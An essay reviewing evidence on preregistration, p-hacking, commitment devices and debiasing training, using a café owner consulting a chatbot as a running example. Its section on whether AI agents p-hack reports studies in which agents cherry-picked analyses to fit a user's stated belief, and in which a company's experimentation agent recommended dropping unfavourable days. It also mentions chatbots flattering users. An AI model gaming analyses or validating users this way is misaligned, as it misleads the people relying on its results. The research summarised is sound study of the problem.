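Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University became famous for studies reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recounts how investigators then found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers, and Wansink resigned.

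P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. But that 5% applies only to a single analysis. If a researcher ran 20 independent analyses of an effect that didn't exist, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

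Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, but a few flexible choices can still produce many false positives. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation by Simmons and colleagues that allowed five common kinds of flexibility, such as switching between two outcome measures or adding more participants. Together they raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%. Even an honest researcher can make such choices. If a result disappoints her, she may notice suspicious outliers that she would never have looked for if it had pleased her.

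Researchers cannot edit a registration once they have filed it. In a thorough one, they state their hypotheses, when they will stop collecting data, how they will measure each outcome, which data they will exclude, which statistical test they will run and what result would count against the hypotheses. The café owner's stopping rule and decision criterion would both fit in a registration.

Researchers can still run other analyses, provided they label them exploratory, meaning that these analyses suggest ideas for a later study to test. The dated plan lets readers tell a prediction from an explanation that the researchers thought of after seeing the results. Without the plan, researchers can easily present such an explanation as a prediction, a practice known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

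### Registered and unregistered studies compared

The most direct comparison in psychology found little sign that registration prevents p-hacking. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 registered studies that had earned a badge or prize for registering with 193 unregistered studies on related subjects. If registration prevents p-hacking, the registered studies should have reported fewer positive results and smaller effects. But the proportion of positive results was nearly the same in both groups, and the difference in effect sizes could have been due to chance.

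*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* reports that the registered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537 in unregistered studies. Registered studies also more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

The registered studies' larger samples make the comparison harder to interpret. A study with more participants is more likely to detect a real effect, so the registered studies should have had more positive results if nothing else had differed. That increase could have hidden a drop in false positives. The estimate for effect sizes was also imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.04. Registration may therefore have had a modest benefit that the study missed.

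Researchers also choose whether to register their studies, and careful researchers may be more likely to do so. That would make registered studies look better even if registering did nothing, so it can't easily explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no difference. It could more easily explain a more favourable result from economics.

Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to leave a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance, because researchers stop searching once they reach it. Hilda Bastian reports in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (PLOS Blogs) that the registered trials showed as much sign of p-hacking as the unregistered ones, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show less.

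We would expect this if the effect depends on how detailed the plan is. In economics, a registration may record little more than that a trial exists, which leaves researchers free to choose their analysis later. But economists who write full plans may also be more scrupulous than those who register only the basics, and Brodeur and colleagues could not assign the plans at random.

### Accepting a study before anyone knows the results

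In 2013 the psychologist Chris Chambers introduced a stricter format, the Registered Report, which more than 350 journals had adopted by 2024. Researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect any data, and reviewers can ask for changes to the design. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan, which reviewers check once the results are in.

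*Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, collects comparisons of registered studies with ordinary papers from several fields. Some of the earlier comparisons made registration look effective, but they counted Registered Reports and simple registrations together.

| What researchers compared with ordinary papers | Measure | Registered | Ordinary |
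|---|---|---|---|
| Simple registrations | Typical effect size | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Both formats together | Typical effect size | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both formats together | Significant results | 48% | 66% |
| Registered Reports | Positive results | 44% | 96% |

Less p-hacking can explain only part of the very large difference in the last row. Ordinary journals often reject studies that find nothing, and many researchers never submit them, whereas a Registered Report is published whatever it finds. Selection could also contribute. Anne Scheel, who led the comparison, has pointed out that researchers who get spectacular results may do better with a prestigious journal that doesn't offer Registered Reports. Those who expect such results therefore have a reason to avoid the format, which could leave it with more than its share of doubtful hypotheses.

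Even so, Registered Reports have by far the best record of any form of scientific precommitment. Like simple registration, they limit what researchers can do about a disappointing result. They also promise publication whatever the result, so researchers have less reason to be disappointed.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Simple registrations perform poorly partly because researchers often don't follow them. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* examined 100 registered meta-analyses, chosen at random from the 382 that psychologists published in 2021. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, so researchers have many choices about which studies to include and how to combine them.

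All 100 departed from their plans at least once. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight. A typical plan also covered only 13 of the 23 decisions that the researchers looked for.

The pattern goes back to the start of registration in psychology. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. According to Bastian, only three either followed their plan completely or disclosed every deviation. Fourteen included unplanned analyses, and only three of those said so. Five left out promised analyses, and two of those explained the omission. Bastian notes that some of the other deviations were trivial or debatable.

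A deviation can also improve a study. If half the participants misread a question, analysing their answers as planned would be foolish. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who defends registration, argues that researchers should depart from a plan when this makes their conclusions more valid. Readers still need to know about the change, because researchers can find a good reason for almost any change after seeing the results.

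Some decisions never make it into a plan because nobody realises they are decisions. Van Drimmelen and colleagues observed medical researchers running a registered trial in the Netherlands and saw the researchers make some choices without considering any alternative. The café owner could likewise plan her question carefully and never notice that she always asks it just after a bad day at work.

A registration can only expose deviations if someone compares it with the finished paper. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 519 researchers, and 70% said they checked registrations at least some of the time when reviewing papers, a figure that may include people who rarely check. Respondents also gave more credence to significant results from registered tests, and named signalling credibility as one of their main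 motives for registering. If readers trust registered results more without checking the plan, a vague registration adds about as much credibility as a strict one.

Some researchers argue that plans should include the analysis code, as in the paper *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*. A programmer could carry out a plan such as "We will exclude outliers and control for income" in dozens of ways, but writing the code in advance commits the researcher to one of them.

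Details missing from a written method probably matter more in some studies than in others. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the written method of one team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The agents had to fill in whatever the team had left out, and could deviate from the method where that seemed justified. Their estimates clustered around the team's, so in this case the missing details did not affect the conclusion.

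### What critics say registration cannot do

Some critics think registration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a result's credibility depends more on how well a theory explains the phenomenon than on the correct use of statistical tests. A researcher could register a hunch, confirm it and still not know why it was true. Defenders can accept this, since a registration is only meant to show whether a prediction was made before the results were known. If the café owner has a poor theory of what makes cafés succeed, she will also write a poor criterion.

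The psychologist Chris Donkin criticised pre-registration more directly at a 2024 workshop on registration at the Royal Society in London, arguing that "I said it beforehand" is as arbitrary a reason for choosing an analysis as the size of its p-value. Bastian replies that choosing by p-value is the opposite of arbitrary because it pushes the published evidence in a consistent direction, and that someone who picks an analysis without knowing the result will find it much harder to steer the evidence.

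Maziarz accepts that a good registration makes an individual study more credible, but doubts that even perfect registrations would stop conflicting results from accumulating in a field. Small design choices can change a study's results, and experienced researchers often know in which direction. For example, a company testing an old antihistamine that causes a dry mouth can compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that also causes a dry mouth. The sugar pill may make the drug look better, because patients who notice a side effect can guess that they are taking the drug. The company could choose the sugar pill for this reason, register it and follow the plan exactly. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. The café owner would do much the same if she wrote down criteria that she already knew her plan would meet. Because journals reward novelty, different teams have a reason to register whichever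 designs are likely to contradict earlier findings.

Defenders say that many other criticisms are mistaken. Moin Syed, who attended the workshop, lists several, including the claims that registration forbids exploratory analysis and that researchers cannot change their plans. Lakens adds that it is too early to test whether registration reduces bias while so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it is less helpful to anyone deciding whether to register, because registration has usually produced vague plans and undisclosed deviations.

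The defenders also disagree about how complete a plan must be. Hardwicke and Wagenmakers think a plan covering some decisions brings some of the benefit, while Lakens and colleagues think only a full plan prevents bias. Brodeur's results fit the stricter view better, though a partial plan could have a benefit too small for that kind of study to detect.

### Whether AI agents p-hack

P-hacking used to take time and some statistical skill. AI agents can now write the code, run the analyses and draft the report, so it matters a lot whether they will search for the result their user wants.

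Bertran and colleagues tested this with 4,946 runs on three datasets, using four AI models. In each run, an agent decided whether the data supported a hypothesis. Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. In two further prompts, the researchers asked the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and in the stronger one they openly encouraged p-hacking.

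The instruction to search had a large effect, while just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest one. Agents given the strongest prompt supported the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 57% of those with the strongest prompt, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

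*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that a stated belief can be enough to influence an AI agent's analysis. Each agent received a short paragraph expressing a view, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

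Agents with opposing views tended to report opposing results. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and people's attitudes.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration views accepted it as a finding, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and began adjusting for them. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty treated unwelcome studies in much the same way in the 1979 experiment.

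The length of the search may explain why stated beliefs mattered more in Miao's experiment than in Bertran's. Miao's two groups got almost identical results in the first round, then drifted apart over the next nine as each agent used what it had seen to decide what to try next. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report. Other differences between the experiments, such as the AI models used and the wording of the prompts, could also have contributed.

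Reviewers would have struggled to catch the problem, because most of the analyses were defensible on their own and the bias lay in which one the agent chose to report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses. In a sample of 40, 31 passed with most of the human judges, who had doctoral-level training in statistics.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. Some staff asked it whether the new version did significantly better in any seven-day period, or whether there was a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

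But agents don't always look for the flattering result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out two research projects largely by themselves. They began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people asked for predictions had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. This is a very small sample, and there is no sign that anyone pressed the agents for a particular answer. Together, the studies suggest that an agent's willingness to p-hack depends heavily on what its user seems to want. This is a problem for motivated reasoners, who may reveal what they want without realising it.

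### What a registration is worth when analysis is cheap

In Miao's experiment, an agent ran 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. In 2023, Horton and colleagues discussed experiments that use AI models in place of human participants. They argued that registration makes little sense when running another experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again.

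Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. When experiments were expensive, cost limited how many versions researchers could try. Now they can try thousands and publish one, and readers who rerun the published version will get the same result without learning about the rest. She demonstrates this with 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether AI models show anchoring, varying details such as the model and the system prompt. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse.

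Her proposed registration form asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries and the rules for discarding replies. It also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. That last item matters most, because otherwise they could try several combinations first and register whichever one worked, but it relies on them to answer honestly.

Withholding data from researchers gives stronger protection. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) proposes that a third party hold back part of the data while the analyst experiments with the rest, and release it only once the analyst has settled on a method. The title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests another way to do this, which is to preregister an analysis for a language model that doesn't exist yet, so that researchers cannot have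 already tried the analysis on it.

Easy analysis therefore weakens registrations most when they cover existing data, because researchers could have run hundreds of analyses before writing the plan. A plan for data that nobody has collected keeps its value. The same applies to the café owner, who can try out her question on a chatbot as often as she likes before she writes it down, but can't count next month's passers-by in advance.

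Cheap analysis also makes p-hacking easier to expose. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among all the results that sound analyses of the same data could have given:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

Miao and colleagues used AI agents to generate 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data for about $100, then compared them with what the human teams had reported. Each reported result received an m-value, which is lower when the result is more extreme relative to those analyses. If only 2% of the analyses gave a result as high as the reported one, m would be 0.04. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results should have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, and among statistically significant results the figure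 was 40%.

Jessica Hullman's *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such figures. Hullman asked the AI agent Claude Code to reanalyse one of her own papers in many ways, and it summarised the results by counting how many were significant. She objects that the alternative analyses are not a random sample of anything, so the count has no clear meaning. The same objection applies to the m-value, because it depends on which analyses the agents try. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and report that a different AI system agreed on 93% of the results that fell below 0.05. This is only partly reassuring, because two AI systems can favour the same analyses.

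### What a person planning alone would lack

The plans with the best record in science were specific. In Registered Reports, reviewers also checked the plans, and a journal accepted the study before there were any results. The café owner can make her plan for a chat specific too, but she has no reviewer to tell her that her criterion is too easy or to notice if she drops it.

The café owner also has no equivalent of acceptance in advance, which lets a journal promise a scientist that a disappointing result will count for as much as an exciting one. Nobody can promise her that she will be as happy in her old job as she would be running her own café, so her plan would have to work even though she still wanted one of the answers.

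Her private note would most resemble a simple registration that no reviewer reads, the form of scientific precommitment with the least evidence behind it. It could still help her. The psychologist E.J. Wagenmakers told the Royal Society workshop that spelling out his expectations beforehand helps him notice when he was wrong. She doesn't need an audience for that, as long as she rereads the note.

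## Whether people adopt and keep commitment devices

A commitment device, such as the £100 pledge to a friend, would make the café owner's plan harder to abandon. Economists have tested such devices with smokers, savers, gamblers and students. The devices often help on average, but most people decline the ones that put their money at risk, and many who accept them still fail to meet their goals. People who need a device against biased reasoning also usually feel objective, so they may see no reason to use one.

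### Who should want a device

Present bias explains why people break plans they meant to keep. Suppose a smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 6 and its eventual harm at 10, and counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday he thinks about Monday's cigarette. The pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so he counts them as 3 and 5 and decides not to smoke. On Monday the pleasure is immediate and counts as 6, while the harm still counts as 5, so he smokes.

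A penalty can change this. If smoking carries a later penalty of 3, the total future loss is 13, which he counts as 6.5, and he resists. A penalty of 1 is too small because it raises the total only to 11, which he counts as 5.5, so he smokes and incurs the penalty as well.

If he foresees his lapse exactly, he will choose the larger penalty. If he wrongly expects to give the future its full weight on Monday, he will think he can resist unaided and see no point in a device. If he only partly foresees the lapse, he can end up worse off than in either case. Suppose he expects to count the future at 55% of its value. He knows he needs help, because 5.5 is less than 6, but he thinks a penalty of 1 will be just enough (55% of 11 is 6.05). He therefore signs up for that penalty, but smokes anyway and loses his money.

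### Staking money on a promise

In the classic trial, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), staff from a bank in the Philippines approached smokers in the street and invited them to open an account with at least 50 pesos, about $1. Most could then add money each week when a collector visited. After six months, account holders took a urine test for traces of nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

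Only 11% of the smokers signed up. Offering the contract raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points, so if it helped only those who signed, it got roughly a quarter of them to quit. Smokers knew the test date and could have passed by abstaining for a few days. But in a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake, the quit rate was still more than a third higher in the group offered the contract than in the control group. Of those who signed, 66% failed to quit. The money may not be the only reason the others succeeded, since clients also had to face the collector.

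John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, let Philippine savers choose their own penalty for missing regular deposits. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. The offer raised average savings substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted. Small penalties explain the defaults better than bad luck does, because 80% had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and nearly all clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed their plan. People who were more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. Many of the defaulters may therefore have underestimated the penalty they needed, like the smoker who thought a penalty of 1 would be enough.

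An earlier savings trial had similarly mixed results. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 bank clients an account that restricted withdrawals, and 28% accepted. According to John, average savings rose by 81% over a year, but half of those who opened the account never paid into it again.

Signing up is also weak evidence that someone has foreseen their own lapses. One contract committed college students to attend tutoring if their midterm grade was too low, and fined them if they didn't go. Ten per cent of those offered it signed, but the researchers found no evidence that present-biased students or self-described procrastinators were keener than others. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) found that about half of the people who signed a contract to go to the gym more also signed one to go less. It is hard to see why anyone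 would need both, so some people may have signed out of confusion or politeness. Making people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

### Limits on phones and games

Screen-time tools are closer to what a chatbot user would need, and three field experiments have tested them:

- Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their other apps.
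- Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, asked half of 1,000 students to download Pocket Points, which gives students shopping discounts for keeping their phones locked in class.
- Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, let players of an online game limit their own play.

| Device | Share who used it | Average effect of offering it |
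|---|---|---|
| Daily limits on phone apps | 78% | 22 minutes a day (16%) less on six tempting apps |
| Rewards for a locked phone in class | 53% | Less distraction; slightly higher grades, possibly by chance |
| Limits on online gaming | About 25% | Sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but 5.5% more weeks of play |

The phone limits were unusually popular, partly because participants had answered an advertisement and a survey walked them through choosing limits to match the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

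The limits were also harder to escape than those built into most phones. Users could change a limit, but only from the next day. Most could get extra time when they reached a limit, often only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Only about 4% opted out permanently. A next-day rule might suit the café owner, who could add another chat to her plan but not use it until the next morning.

Students using the classroom app could unlock their phones at any time and lose only some points. Impatient students were less likely to use it, and students who said phones distracted them were no more likely to use it than others. Students asked to download the app also spent less time studying on campus, which may have offset some of the benefit.

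Together, the gaming figures imply only about 4% less play, because players stayed with the game for longer. Acland and Chow think the limits made the game more rewarding. That is fine for a hobby, but a limit on chats could similarly make the café owner comfortable using the chatbot in a way that still misleads her.

### Soft devices and hard ones

A hard commitment device puts money or access at stake, while a soft one relies on reminders, records or promises. *Hard vs. soft commitments* (Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an online game with 1,527 French gamblers. Players chose how many times to pump up a simulated balloon, earning €0.15 per pump but nothing if it burst. After five rounds, about half were allowed to set an upper limit on pumps for the remaining rounds, knowing there was a 25% chance the game would enforce it. More than a third of these players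 set one. Those whose limit the game did not enforce still took fewer risks than before, though enforced limits reduced risk-taking slightly more.

That experiment lasted about 20 minutes, but a soft device can have much longer-lasting effects. In *Helping Students to Succeed*, Brade, Himmler and colleagues (2024) let new university students sign an agreement to follow their programme's recommended schedule. There was no penalty for breaking it, but the students received reminders every semester. The offer raised the share who graduated within five years by 15 percentage points. Reminders without an agreement raised it by 6 points, which could have been due to chance. The agreement helped most among students who had applied late, whom the researchers suspected of procrastinating.

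Promises don't always work, however. Brade and colleagues cite a trial in which students on an online course could commit to a time for watching the lectures. The option had no effect in the short term, and the students who were offered it did worse in the long term.

Some people want strict rules. Sakong, Beshears and Choi, in *Self Control and Liquidity*, asked people to divide money between an ordinary account and one with restrictions. When both paid the same interest, people put the most money in the restricted account when it banned early withdrawals altogether. But people often abandon strict tools once the tools become irritating. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, describe earlier research on HabitLab, a tool that offered easier and harder ways to cut screen time. Its users tended to start with the harder ones and move to easier ones, though they still hoped to go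 back.

Lukoff and colleagues tested a commitment device that people could switch off at will. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube habits watched videos through a special app. It opened on recommendations one week and on a search box another. In a third week, users could switch between the two. Participants generally found that the switchable version kept them focused on their goals without stopping them from exploring. The study was small and the people in it already wanted to change, but it suggests that a commitment device can help even when it is easy to switch off.

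Any commitment device the café owner chooses will be fairly soft, because she can always open a different chatbot. Users like chatbots that agree with them, which gives her a reason to switch.

### Whether people want protection from their own bias

A smoker usually knows that cigarettes tempt him, but a motivated reasoner may not notice any temptation because her reasoning feels fair to her. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others the bias blind spot. Someone with this blind spot will probably see no point in a commitment device, like a smoker who expects to resist unaided. The original police-chief experiment also suggested that feeling objective is not good evidence of being objective.

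However, some people foresee their own bias and will pay to prevent it. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) asked participants to recommend one of two products to a client. These advisers received a clue about the quality of one product and would earn a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular one. All of them learned about both the clue and the commission before giving their advice, but when the commission conflicted with the client's interests, those who saw the clue first gave more honest advice.

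The researchers then let advisers choose the order. Thirty per cent were willing to pay to see the clue first, and 41% to see the commission first. Some advisers therefore wanted to guard against their own bias, but a larger share seem to have wanted to be free to act on it.

Wanting the commitment device was not enough to improve advice if advisers didn't get it. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first were about 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them when it was wrong for the client. There was no such gap among advisers who didn't get their preferred order.

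These advisers had an obvious conflict of interest, which probably made the risk of bias easier to foresee. The café owner earns no commission, so she lacks that warning sign. She is in effect both the adviser and the client, and she benefits from a biased answer by staying hopeful for a few more weeks.

Even people who recognise the risk may not act on it. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *Blinding curiosity*, studied whether people would hide potentially biasing information from themselves, as a professor might remove names from essays before marking them. Curiosity made people less likely to do so. On an earlier poster with the same title, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2018) reported that 60.4% of participants chose to learn who had painted a picture before estimating its attractiveness, and that their estimates went up if the name was famous.

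*Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) found that people often chose to see information even though they agreed that they shouldn't and that it would probably bias them. Encouraging them to reflect first made them more willing to stay blind. A later review, *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025), adds that people wrongly believe the biasing information will be useful, and the café owner could easily believe the same about one more reply from the AI.

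Some chatbot users see part of the problem. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), users' advice includes noticing when ChatGPT validates them too much and asking it to do so less. But it is easier to notice a chatbot's flattery than to notice that your own questions invite it.

### What a penalty can attach to

Even if the café owner wanted a commitment device, a £100 penalty for "being biased" would be impossible to enforce, because a lapse in reasoning is much harder to detect than a cigarette or a withdrawal. A urine test can reveal smoking, and a bank records every transaction, but her friend can't tell whether she weighed two replies fairly, and she can't reliably tell either.

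The penalty therefore has to depend on observable steps, such as how many chats she started, whether she used the agreed wording and whether she wrote down her criterion before the first reply. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's device worked this way by controlling the order in which advisers saw the information, so nobody had to judge whether they reasoned fairly.

Such a rule still wouldn't stop her from asking a loaded question. A penalty also gives her a reason to hide a second chat from her friend, and perhaps delete it. If she only had to log each chat, she would have less reason to hide it and could still see later how often she had broken her rule. I would start with the log and add a penalty only if she kept ignoring it.

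### A contract for using AI

The closest test of a commitment device for AI use comes from a programming course. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) had 217 students write their own rules for using tools like ChatGPT. A typical rule was to ask for help only after being stuck for 30 to 40 minutes. Students revisited their rules after each of two midterm exams. They earned a few marks for completing the exercise, but nobody enforced the rules.

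Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 58% said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Another 13% said they had forgotten about it between reflections, and 11% said they had abandoned their rules under pressure, often from deadlines. These figures probably make the contract look more effective than it was, because the students were reporting to their own instructors. There was also no control group, and students who thought differently about using AI may not have used it differently.

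The contract was meant to stop students from relying too much on AI, a more familiar temptation than motivated reasoning. Students could tell when they were letting ChatGPT do their homework, and some still gave in. Others wrote rules that allowed what they already wanted to do. One planned to have AI find the solutions, arguing that people would work this way after graduation anyway. The café owner could likewise write a rule that lets her ask again whenever a reply seems "unhelpful".

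Nobody seems to have tested whether a device with money or access at stake can reduce motivated reasoning with a chatbot. The students' experience suggests that more frequent reminders would be an easy improvement. Their rules were in a document that they had to open only three times in eleven weeks, and several asked to be reminded more often. For the café owner, this could mean keeping her rules where she will see them each time she starts a chat.

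## Whether debiasing lasts and transfers outside the laboratory

Several of the students who wrote contracts for using AI forgot about them within weeks. Any defence that a person has to remember runs this risk. Suppose the café owner takes a short course on confirmation bias in January and opens the chatbot in March. The course helps her only if its effect lasts two months and carries over from the exercises to her own plan. Psychologists call these retention and transfer. Many experiments have reduced bias on the day of the training, but very few have tested both retention and transfer.

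### What would count as transfer

A convincing test would give people a new task some time after the training, with no reminder of the training and something real at stake. The task has to be new because someone who has practised Wason's number puzzle may have learned only how to solve that puzzle. Real stakes matter because they give people a reason to want a particular answer.

A participant who returns to the laboratory for a second bias test gets a very strong cue to reason carefully, and this is easy to overlook. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped establish the study of cognitive bias, doubted that training would help much in daily life. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, quote a 2018 interview in which he allowed that long training might teach people to reason more carefully when something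 cues them to, but said that everyday life rarely supplies such cues and that most people forget the rules once an argument gets heated.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested whether the effects of debiasing training last and transfer. For retention, they required a test at least two weeks after the training. For transfer, they required real behaviour in a different and realistic setting, measured without people knowing that it was connected to the training. Of the 52 articles they found, only 12 measured retention adequately, and only one of those measured transfer.

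Twelve out of 23 is a fairer count than 12 out of 52, because 29 of the articles were not proper studies of reducing cognitive bias. Some were about another kind of bias, and 15 weren't experiments. Of the other 11 proper studies, six tested people only on tasks much like the ones they had trained on, and five tested neither retention nor transfer.

Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing helps people make better decisions in real life. The problem was a lack of tests more than failed tests. They searched for "debiasing" and "bias mitigation", and acknowledged that research on better decision-making can go by other names. They also suspected that some unsuccessful studies were never published, which would make the published record too favourable.

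*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found the small average benefit of training mentioned earlier. It has since pooled 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, far more than Korteling and colleagues had. But the trials took place in education, so having more of them doesn't settle what happens after people leave the classroom.

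### Games and videos about bias

Eleven of the 12 studies Korteling reviewed used games or videos, many of them made for the US intelligence agencies. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two of the best-known experiments. In the first, 243 people in Pittsburgh either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is the habit of attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation would explain it.

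In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that could elicit each bias. After every level they learned how biased they had been, saw how they might have avoided it, and did practice problems with immediate feedback. The video explained the same biases and gave examples and advice, but viewers only watched.

Everyone took a bias test before the training and another immediately afterwards, and 196 of them took a third online eight weeks later. The table gives the fall in bias since the first test as a standardised effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

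| Bias | Game, same day | Game, after 8 weeks | Video, same day | Video, after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

These are large effects for an hour's training, although the game's effect on confirmation bias fell by almost half in two months. A second experiment used another game and video about three other biases, including anchoring. Twelve weeks later, overall bias was still 24% lower among people who had played the game and 19% lower among those who had watched the video.

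The blind spot result is the most interesting one for precommitment, because an hour-long intervention that makes people less confident in their objectivity might also make them more willing to adopt a rule. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The main weakness is that every participant received some training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking the same sort of test three times. Korteling and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Rhodes and colleagues in which one group watched a video unrelated to bias. That group had also improved eight weeks later, though less than the people who had played the games.

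One of Morewedge's own results supports the same conclusion. The test included six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and the game taught only three. After eight weeks, the improvement was 0.24 on the kinds it had taught and 0.65 on the kinds it hadn't. The researchers take this as a sign that the training generalised, and perhaps it did, but we would normally expect training to help most with what it teaches, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the test. Familiarity can't explain why the game worked better than the video, since both groups took the same tests and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

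The training also works on professionals, at least by this kind of measure. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, recruited most of the national risk analysts in one European country, along with comparable master's students. A single session reduced confirmation bias in both groups. This is encouraging for people who assess the risk of wars and pandemics, but less biased answers don't necessarily lead to more accurate forecasts.

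### The racing case

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the one study that met Korteling's standard for transfer. HEC Paris, a business school, offered students in three graduate programmes a free session with the game about the missing neighbour and told them it could improve their managerial decisions. All but two of the 318 students volunteered. They booked a session within a 20-day period and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

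Meanwhile, a teacher in one course of each programme handed out a business case that wasn't on the syllabus. Some students had already played the game and others had not. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Excluding 26 students who might have seen the case before left 182 trained students and 108 untrained ones.

In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team whose engines have been failing. The team can race, which promises large rewards if the engine holds, or withdraw and take a certain loss. The story and the payoffs make racing look attractive. One graph shows the temperature on the days when engines failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph shows the temperature on the days when they didn't fail. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. The case is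 modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

The café owner could make the same mistake with rents. If she looked up only the cafés that had closed, she would find both high and low rents and might conclude that rent doesn't matter. She would also have to look up the cafés that stayed open to discover that nearly all of them pay low rent.

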